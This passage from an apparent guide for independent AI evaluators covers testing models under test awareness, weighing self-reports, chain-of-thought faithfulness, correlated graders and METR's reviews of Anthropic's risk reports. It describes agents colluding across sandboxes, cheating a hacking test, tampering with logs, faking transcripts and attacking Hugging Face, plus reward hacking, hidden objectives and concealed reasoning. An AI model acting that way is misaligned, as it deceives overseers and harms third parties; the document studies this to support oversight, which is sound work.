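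The evaluator should start from real work by asking for a random sample of past tasks and replaying them, as OpenAI did, with customers' private data removed. It should then check how realistic the replays are. OpenAI had a model compare each replayed record with the original and pick the genuine one. The model picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In its 2026 review, METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on real incidents and on what the companies' training rewarded. Staged scenarios are still useful for situations too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a chance to steal the model's weights.

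For each set of tasks, the evaluator should report the rate of unauthorised actions separately for runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test and runs in which it didn't. The two groups may contain different kinds of task, so this comparison does not show that recognising a test caused any difference in the rates. If the developer allows it, the evaluator can edit the model's remarks about being tested, or steer the model, and measure the effect on the rate directly.

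The evaluator should run the same tasks on checkpoints from before and after each major stage of training, and track the warning sign and the behaviour separately. If the model remarks less often that it lacks permission and the access log shows less unauthorised access, the training probably worked. If the remarks disappear but the unauthorised access continues, the training removed only the warning sign. OpenAI tracked one such sign for Astra, the model's reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, because it recognised that the model might stop writing this reasoning down. Developers may object that early checkpoints reveal how they train, but the evaluator can run the comparison on the developer's servers and publish only the trend.

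**Evaluators should use internal measurements and test them on models with no planted problem.** A probe's result should count as evidence only if the evaluator knows how often the probe misses a planted problem and how often it raises a false alarm. The double negatives in the UK AISI game show why some of the models without a planted problem should have strange but harmless habits. The developer must also not use the probe in training.

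The evaluator should keep some test tasks hidden from the developer until the developer has settled on a final checkpoint. The tasks usually run on the developer's servers, where its staff could read them in the logs, so the contract should forbid the developer to train on them or show them to the people who train the model. A developer can fairly object that it cannot fix a problem it doesn't know about. The evaluator can address this by promptly describing the type of failure, keeping the exact tasks secret and replacing any that leak.

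**Ask for a written history of each signal.** The developer should list every measure it offers as evidence of alignment and say what it did with that measure during training. How much a good result counts depends on the answer:

| What the developer did with the measure | What a good result is worth |
|---|---|
| Did not use it before fixing the final checkpoint | Full weight, apart from the problem of recognition |
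| Watched it during training and changed course when it looked bad | Somewhat less; the evaluator should ask what changed |
| Used it to choose between checkpoints | Less; the evaluator should retest the chosen checkpoint on fresh tasks |
| Trained on similar tasks but not on the measure itself | Good evidence about that type of task and weaker evidence about others |
| Trained directly against it | Very little without an independent record of the behaviour |

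Developers will sometimes get this history wrong without meaning to. METR's review drew partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. In August, Anthropic disclosed considerable grading pressure on chains of thought. A company can apply such pressure by accident, for instance when a grader meant to score only the final answer also receives the reasoning. The evaluator should therefore ask for a sample of what the graders received rather than rely on the developer's account of what it intended them to receive.

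## Weighing what a model says about itself

An evaluator can also question the model. This is cheap, but the developer has trained the way the model talks about itself, so its words need separate weighing. After the agent has opened the database, the evaluator could collect four kinds of self-report:

- an answer about its aims, such as whether it would ever use a password nobody gave it;
- an admission or denial of a particular act, such as opening this database;
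- the reasoning text it wrote while working;
- a grade, in which the model or a sibling from the same developer scores the transcript.

For each statement a model makes about itself, the evaluator should ask whether the relevant information is present in the model's context or activations and can affect its reply, whether the model is disposed to give that information, and whether training has shaped the model's words independently of the facts.

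| Self-report | Does the model know? | Is it disposed to say? | How training may have shaped the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about aims | Uncertain; an aim can steer behaviour without the model having any description of it | A model with a hidden aim has a reason to deny it | Developers teach models how to describe themselves |
| Admission of an act | Usually, while the record is in its context, though it may not realise that it broke a rule | Depends on whether training rewarded or punished admissions | Confessing or denying can become a habit |
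| Reasoning text | Partly; some influences never reach the text | It writes mainly to solve the task, not to inform a reader | Graders that see the text may reward reasoning that looks acceptable |
| Grade of itself or a sibling | It has the transcript but may share the blind spot behind the mistake | It may favour work that resembles its own | Grader and graded model often learned from similar data |

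### What a denial is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned and asks the model directly whether it is. Assume for now that aligned models always say no and that misaligned models admit it half the time. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned and 900 are aligned. Fifty of the misaligned models and all 900 aligned ones deny being misaligned. A denial therefore lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 50/950, or about 5.3%.

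If training has cut admissions to 5%, 95 of the 100 misaligned models deny being misaligned. The chance that a model is misaligned after it denies it is then 95/995, or about 9.5%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing by asking. A developer can cause this without meaning to hide anything, because models sometimes invent alarming claims about themselves and it is reasonable to train them not to.

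Aligned models that falsely confess hardly affect the value of a denial, but they greatly reduce the value of an admission:

| Misaligned models that admit it | Aligned models that falsely confess | Chance of misalignment after a denial | After an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 9.6% | 36% |
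| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, both kinds of model confess equally often, so neither answer carries any information.

Asking a model repeatedly whether it is misaligned may not tell an evaluator more than asking once. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% estimate that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model had an independent 50% chance of admitting it each time, ten denials would reduce that estimate to about 0.01%. But if half of all misaligned models always admit it and the other half never do, ten denials reduce it only to 5.3%, the same as one denial. Training tends to produce settled habits, so the evaluator should assume something closer to the second case.

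### Whether models can observe themselves

Conversation alone cannot show whether a model has any access to its own internal states, because its training data are full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by planting a known state in nine of Anthropic's Claude models and checking whether they reported it:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" and a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words. What remained represented the concept.
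2. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. Lindsey added the concept's pattern to the activations while the model answered.
4. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, so that it could not have noticed the injection by reading its own output.

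Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so its false-alarm rate is below about 3% by the rule of three.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% of the time with an injection. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had detected the concept. An evaluator who asks a vague question about hidden aims could likewise get many meaningless yeses. Training also affected the error rate. Some model versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that had not happened.

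Another of these experiments tested the model's account of its intent. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model said it had chosen the word. Its account therefore depended on its internal state, not only on the text, but the second account was false. If the agent says that it meant to open the database, the evaluator still needs other evidence of intent.

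Lindsey distinguishes whether a model's statement about itself is accurate from whether it is grounded in the model's internal state. A model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without examining itself. "I have no hidden aims" can also be true without being grounded, and in that case the model would say it just as readily if it were false.

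The paper describes these abilities as highly unreliable and warns that the models may have made up the vivid details in their replies. The experiments also tested only single concepts that researchers had just inserted. An aim built into the weights by training may leave nothing comparable for the model to detect. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so an evaluator should not assume that the 20% applies to current models.

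A follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), uses nearly the same question but tells the model that half the trials are controls with no injection. It also scores whether the model detects an injection separately from whether it names the concept. An evaluator who plans to rely on a model's self-reports could copy both features by planting known facts in half the trials and recording what the model says in the rest.

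### What reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text differs from an answer to a question because the model produces it while working, often before anyone has asked about its conduct. It can still omit what influenced the result. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

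If a model mentions a hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint swayed its answer, reading reasoning that doesn't mention the hint would lower an evaluator's estimate that it swayed the answer from 50% to just 43% (0.375/0.875). If the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the missing permission, that is similarly weak evidence that the agent was unaware of the problem.

Tests that use simple hints may exaggerate the problem of omissions in reasoning text, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued in a 2025 METR post that reasoning text may be highly informative despite such omissions. A model usually needs to write out the steps to work through a complicated influence. This argument is strong for a long plan to evade a monitor but weak for a one-step decision to type a password. It also weakens as models such as Astra become able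 to do more without written reasoning.

Other results depend on the kind of test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, mentioned such influences substantially more reliably than models without a reasoning stage. That study used only one benchmark, with hints that tempted the model to agree with the user. The paper also describes a study which found that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. For example, a model's reasoning about the database task could be true in every sentence but leave out the one about permission.

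Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of yes-or-no questions that could not both have the same answer. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

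An evaluator who is allowed to edit a model's reasoning can test whether a stated reason affected what the model did. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. Suppose an agent wrote that the user had granted it access to a database, then opened the database. The evaluator can delete that sentence and rerun the task from that point many times. If the agent opens the database just as often, the claimed permission probably wasn't the reason.

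The evaluator should also compare the model's reasoning with its final message, since the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses this for open-weight models. An agent may note in its reasoning that it lacked permission and then report only that it finished the task.

### Training models to admit what they did

A developer can raise a low admission rate by rewarding admissions. OpenAI researchers tried this with GPT-5 in December 2025. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that exercised its abilities. A quarter of the time, the model did the task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy, and the researchers trained it on the report instead of the task.

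OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a training method that rewards a model's main answer for many qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, but rewards its confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession counts against the model, so admitting that it cheated on a test raises its reward.

In OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model failed to comply and then did not confess in an average of 4.4% of runs, which OpenAI calls "false negatives". This is a share of all runs, but the denial calculation requires a share of violations. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it had broken its instructions in half the runs, but 44% if it had broken them in only 10%. An evaluator should ask for the number of violations and the number of confessions separately, for each type of misbehaviour.

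Confession training works best for acts that the model can see in its own record. It helps less if the model didn't realise it was breaking a rule, for instance because it mistook the password in the configuration file for one it was meant to use. Training also requires a person or another model to judge whether each confession was honest. If the judge cannot detect a violation, a false claim of compliance may earn full reward, so the training could teach the model to confess only what the judge would find. Evaluators can test for this by planting violations that the developer's judge is known to miss.

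### Training models to disclose hidden objectives

A model's admission of what it did is easier to check than its admission of what it was trying to achieve. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tried to elicit the second kind by training on the first, fine-tuning models on 770 examples of a model admitting its own factual errors. The paper then used the system prompt to give models a misaligned objective to pursue covertly in complex agentic tasks, and interrogated them over several turns.

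The fine-tuned models disclosed the objective almost every time. Interrogators could tell which agents had a hidden objective and what it was. Questioning models without the fine-tuning, having another model monitor them, and writing the start of a confession for them to continue had almost no success. The fine-tuning still worked when the researchers told the agents to keep the objective secret and gave them a decoy to confess to instead.

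The near-zero result without fine-tuning means denials from those models carried almost no information. With fine-tuning, the same question could be very useful. If 95% of misaligned models admitted they were misaligned and 1% of aligned models falsely confessed, a denial would lower the 10% prior to about 0.6%, and an admission would raise it to about 91%.

But each agent's objective was written in its system prompt, so the experiment tested whether the agent would disclose an objective it could read. A model that acquired an aim in training may have no such text to report. *Spilling the Beans* therefore gives good evidence about whether models will disclose aims they know they have, and much weaker evidence about whether they know their own aims.

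An evaluator who uses the method also needs comparison models, some with a planted objective and some without, to tell real disclosure from a trained habit of confessing.

### Models that grade themselves or their relatives

Developers increasingly use their own models to run and score assessments, because there are too many transcripts for staff to read. Even Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether other Claude models' replies showed introspection. A model can also apply the same standard to millions of confidential records without showing them to anyone outside the company.

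Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, shows why the choice of grader matters. It rates research and engineering work on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes AL3 as AI doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to the published figures, Claude worked at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL3 or above for more than 90%.

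Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of automation as a way to show the public how much of the R&D AI performs. If Claude rates the work, it is in effect judging how much of it Claude did. Although the index measures automation rather than alignment, a developer faces the same difficulty when it has its models count unauthorised actions.

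The danger is correlated error, where graders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100 unauthorised actions and a grader misses 20 of them. If a second grader had the same miss rate but made independent errors, both would miss only about 4. If the second grader is a related model that overlooks the same kind of action, both could miss the same 20. Their agreement would then look reassuring but add no evidence beyond the first grader's judgement.

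More data will not remove such an error. Suppose the index's grader is a model that wrongly rates 10% of the work below AL4 as AL4 and makes no other mistakes. A published share of 26% would then correspond to a true share of about 18%, however many tasks the grader had rated. If people reread 100 randomly chosen tasks rated AL4, they would overturn about 32 of those ratings on average, so even a small human check would expose an error of this size.

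The February figure is a partial safeguard, because a grader with the same 10% error rate in February could not have produced a share below 1%. But a grader that confuses AL3 with AL4 will make more mistakes as more of the work reaches AL3, and changing graders between the two dates would also undermine the comparison.

Graders may be biased as well as mistaken. Lindsey cites earlier work in which models showed some ability to recognise their own outputs, which would let a grader favour them. A misaligned grader could also hide misconduct by a related model, though there is no evidence that this affected the index.

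### Checking a model's grades

People should regrade a random sample from every category, including the transcripts that the model passed as clean. Cases that a monitor escalated can't replace this sample. According to Raj, Anthropic's system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones reach humans. Reviewing those 50 helps the company catch serious incidents but doesn't show what the system failed to flag.

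Human graders should rate each transcript before seeing the model's rating, which may influence theirs. At least two of them should grade some of the same transcripts independently. If two experts disagree on a quarter of AL3 and AL4 ratings, a model that disagrees with one of them equally often isn't clearly wrong. The scale may need sharper definitions. Planted cases with known answers help too, since people also overlook things in long transcripts.

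Where privacy rules allow, another developer's model can grade a sample. Its errors are likely to overlap less with the original grader's, but they aren't fully independent, because developers train on much of the same public text. A developer can reasonably refuse to send confidential work to a rival's service, but it can run an open-weight model on its own servers instead.

Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor its key metrics, including those in its September post. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. Agreement on that question would not validate the index, because Claude could lead 26% of the work but speed up research only slightly if people still did the slowest steps. METR also reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted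 had several plausible interpretations.

### Rules for using self-reports

Evaluators should treat a model's admission as a lead to verify. If an agent says it opened a database, the evaluator should look for the entry in the access log and check who had permission to open it. If the log confirms the admission, the evaluator can base the finding on the log. If it doesn't, the admission may be false or the log incomplete, and the developer should help find out which. Logs don't record aims, so if a model admits to one, the evaluator has to work out what a model with that aim would do differently and test for it.

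A model's denial is weak evidence unless the evaluator has measured how often the same model admits things known to be true. The evaluator can have the model commit small planted violations, ask about them afterwards and publish the admission rate next to the denial. This rate may not apply to serious violations, or to questions that the model recognises as part of a test. If nobody has measured a rate, the denial should barely change the evaluator's estimate of the probability of misalignment.

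A model's consistent answers about itself are evidence of self-knowledge only if it could not have learned the expected answer. A model that says in 500 conversations that it respects permissions may only have learned to say so. A more informative test is to invent a new kind of task, ask the model how often it would use a password it happened to find there, and then run the task 200 times in fresh conversations. If the model predicts 15% and uses the password in 14% of runs, it may know something about itself. The evaluator should also ask a different model to predict the first model's behavior. If that model also predicts 15%, the forecast did not require self-knowledge, though it may still help in choosing what to test next.

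## Checking what a company says about itself

Developers also report on themselves, mainly in system cards and risk reports. An evaluator can check these statements more thoroughly than a model's statements about itself, because a company keeps records and employs people who may contradict it. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and outside investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The reviews and the investigation both found errors or omissions in the companies' accounts.

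### How to review a report

An evaluator can work through a system card or risk report in six steps:

1. Break the argument into separate claims, and note which of them would change the conclusion if they were false.
2. Mark the claims that rest on the company's word.
3. Ask for the record behind each marked claim, such as survey responses, test transcripts or monitoring logs.
4. Interview employees in private, preferably before they have seen the company's written answers.
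5. Compare the private and public versions sentence by sentence.
6. List the evidence that should exist if each claim is true, and ask for whatever is missing.

Suppose a developer writes, "Our monitoring of internal agents found no serious unauthorised actions." This is reassuring only if the monitor covered the agents' work and could detect unauthorised actions, and if someone reviewed its alarms. The company's definition of "serious" also matters, since it might exclude an agent that opens a database with a password it happened to find. The evaluator can ask for the monitor's coverage, the share of planted test cases it caught, the list of alarms and the definition of "serious".

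Some claims rest on the company's word even when the company has checked them. When Anthropic explained an unusually large jump in capability with its Mythos model, it said the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. It had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the least able to be substantiated publicly. A reader can only mark such a claim as unverified, but an evaluator could interview the same people without their managers present.

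In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some with several parts. That makes the first step easy. Here is how an evaluator might treat four of them:

| Claim, in brief | What an outsider has to take on trust | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely | That the company would have noticed it in those models | Incident records for the earlier models, including unexplained cases |
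| The alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely | How the company chose its tests | A full count of tests and a random sample of transcripts |
| Safeguards will probably stop reversible harm from internal use | How often the monitors catch a known problem | Results on planted cases, and the share of internal work monitored |
| The list of threats is sufficient | That the company thought of every important threat | A list that outside experts write before reading the company's |

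The same report contains Claude's own review of the risk assessment. The review may catch reasoning errors, but it can't replace an outside check, because Claude is the system being assessed.

The sixth step is the hardest because a company may not know that something is missing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard classifier. It then retroactively worsened its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer might have found the gap by asking for a record showing that the classifier had run on all the relevant traffic, but nobody could have found it by reading the earlier report closely.

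### October 2025: a wrong answer about training

METR's first review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, sample data from alignment tests and a draft review by its own stress-testing team. METR could also ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. METR criticised Anthropic's case about the model's risks and did not build its own.

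Early on, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions on which its assessment would depend. Anthropic had to confirm or reject each one and explain why. The list included these assumptions:

- Anthropic had not directly trained the chain of thought to look acceptable;
- the model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between one visible token and the next;
- nobody had seen any checkpoint deliberately do badly on a test, and monitoring that should have detected this was running;
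- METR knew of every tool or setting that would make the model substantially more capable.

METR published the list but did not have permission to publish the answers.

One of those answers was wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. Asking for details can therefore expose an unintentional error, because someone has to look up the answer instead of repeating what they believe.

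METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the checklist.

One interview is very little evidence. Suppose one in ten knowledgeable employees knows that an answer is wrong and would say so. A single random interview then has a 10% chance of revealing the error, and reaching about 90% would take 22 interviews. Volunteers may be unusually loyal or unusually worried, so they are not a random sample. METR had separately asked Anthropic to make the checklist available to its staff so they could correct it. This is a good idea, but an evaluator should hold the interviews first, because employees who have read the official answer may repeat it.

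METR rated 16 claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its objections were more specific than these ratings suggest:

- The model might recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, so Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out distorted results.
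- In trials of Anthropic's auditing methods, the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding them showed little about rare or subtle ones.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the steps needed to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

Another objection concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Anthropic had trained against the cases it caught. Mentions of reward hacking in the chain of thought then fell at the same rate as the hacks found in the model's code. Anthropic argued that if the model had been learning to hide its hacks, the mentions would have fallen faster than the hacks themselves. METR replied that nobody knows what relative rates to expect from such a model, so the matching rates were weak evidence.

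Anthropic changed the report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes to it.

METR acknowledged that it had not been able to verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power directly and had assumed for many claims that the company was answering in good faith. It also said that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. A dishonest developer could have confirmed the whole checklist, supplied plausible details and briefed the volunteers, so METR's agreement in 2025 was a weak check for deception, though a useful one for mistakes.

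### March and May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

The next report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published it on 11 February and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both, with access to an unredacted text and other material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought it would benefit from more analysis in places. METR agreed that the risk was low, but was concerned that the model's awareness of tests could weaken the alignment assessment and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

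Publishing two reviews lets readers see which version each judgement applies to. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text, and promised another review if other changes materially affected its opinion. Without the review of the February version, a reader might have credited the original report with improvements that came later.

In May METR was much more critical. It had reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Anthropic had shared some non-public material with METR. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

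Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether its model could replace a junior researcher. Nineteen answer no, one leaves the question blank, and the company reports 20 noes. The miscount barely affects the statistics. If the 20 were a random sample and all had said no, up to about 14% of all staff could still think the answer was yes (at 95% confidence). With 19 noes, the limit is about 15%. The small sample is therefore a larger problem than the miscount. But the miscount could hide the only person who had doubts, and a reviewer can find it only by comparing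 the company's summary with the individual responses.

METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on the full automation of AI research. AI could speed up that research substantially, and add to the danger, long before it did all the work.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate key fields of R&D, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The lack of public reports is a limited check, because a developer could automate research internally without anybody outside hearing of it.

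Anthropic again planned changes to the public text, and METR updated its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to account for them. METR still did not think the conclusion had adequate support. A summary saying only that METR "agreed the risk was very low" would have omitted this main finding.

### October and November 2026: two chapters, two levels of access

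METR reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on very different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After receiving Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but kept all its conclusions. The reviewers could judge whether the argument made sense, but they had no underlying records to check it against.

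In this chapter, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from "very low" to "low". A company that raises its own risk rating is more believable than one that never does, but it still chooses what to disclose. thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring overall, presuming that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst without saying so.

The November review covered automated R&D. METR read the private version of the chapter and obtained a lot of other non-public data, because it was also separately assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information but could not stop METR from disclosing that it had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

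### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could compare the public and private wording of the August report. The public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors as a belief that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Brinsa's article appeared on a company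 blog, so these details are worth checking against METR's full review before relying on them. METR's own conclusion about the early-warning threshold is consistent with Brinsa's account.

The public sentence was compatible with the private estimate but left out the uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that the true speed-up exceeds two is then about 46%. If the best estimate were 1.5 with the same standard deviation, the chance would be about 5%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes both cases equally well, but a regulator would want to treat them differently.

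In Anthropic's defense, it believed its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "below two" was its honest best guess. It also gave METR the private text, without which no outsider could have made the comparison. When METR published in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the redactions in METR's separate assessment, saying that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own safety policy.

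Those are good reasons to withhold a training method, but weaker reasons to leave out the word "plausible", since including it would not have helped a rival. An evaluator comparing a private version with a public one should therefore check whether the public version keeps the expressions of doubt as well as the facts and numbers.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

An incident report is harder to check than a risk report, because the company is explaining its own failure. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days in total. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked under contract to METR. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that they had started a week before OpenAI revealed key facts in a talk at the Black Hat security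 conference, so they began without the company's finished public account.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it had considerable control over it. The investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, as Goyal and colleagues point out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

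The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym in sealed sandboxes that should have kept them apart. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. At least one agent refused because it recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious.

In a summary the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Earlier public accounts had described agents looking for answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. That affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would not stop agents that want to deceive the scorer.

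OpenAI published its own technical report the same week. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a draft post that OpenAI's report mostly repeated the Black Hat talk, while the outside report contained many new details. He considered the number of agents the biggest revelation. OpenAI may have left such details out for innocent reasons, like security or lack of time, but readers who had only the company's account would have misjudged the scale of the incident.

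OpenAI also set the period for the outside count of about 1,200 agents. The count covers only 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI defined as in scope for the incident, although Wijk and colleagues say their report covers 26 June to 13 July. Axios reported "thousands" of agents on the message board in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Readers can't tell whether that number reflects a longer period or a mistake, so investigators should always publish the dates with the count.

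In six days, the investigators established what the agents did and much of why they did it. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not change the instructions and see whether the attack happened again.

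Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted something closer to a US air-crash investigation, in which the investigating body decides what to examine and publish. OpenAI could answer that it had no legal duty to invite anybody. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical incidents narrowly. The investigation was therefore much better than the likely alternative of no outside investigation.

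### SecureBio and the chapter on biological weapons

SecureBio's review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons is narrower than METR's work, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish it. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment chapter, but METR had better terms for the R&D chapter. A chapter review starts from the company's argument, while the Hugging Face investigators had original records and access to OpenAI's premises.

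SecureBio's work is also harder for outsiders to check because publishing a model's answers about pathogens could help an attacker. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to redact this work than a survey or a speed-up estimate, and readers have to rely more on the reviewer. SecureBio has said that to draw public conclusions, an outside assessor would need all the non-public data behind the developer's decision and answers to follow-up questions. Reviewers who later examined Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the company had disclosed no such outside assessment of these risks, even though its case relied largely on subjective evidence.

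SecureBio also helped to develop several of the automated tests for Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, a page of notes on the organisation. One measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. SecureBio's experts are therefore well placed to notice if Anthropic misread a result, but less suited to judging whether the tests were good enough. A second reviewer who had no part in developing the tests could examine that question.

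### What victims, employees and public traces add

Victims keep records that the developer does not control. Hugging Face's forensics team reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions over four and a half days from the company's own logs. An investigator can compare a victim's records with the developer's and look for actions that appear in only one set. But a victim's records cover only what reached its systems, so Hugging Face's logs could not show the agents' messages to one another or their interest in the scorer. There is also no victim's record if the victim never notices the attack, or if the agent does its damage inside the developer.

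This second record matters more if agents falsify the first. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. At that rate, an evaluator who drew 40 transcripts at random would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one fake, and might believe it. Checking hashes would not expose transcripts that were already fake when the developer listed them. So in October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

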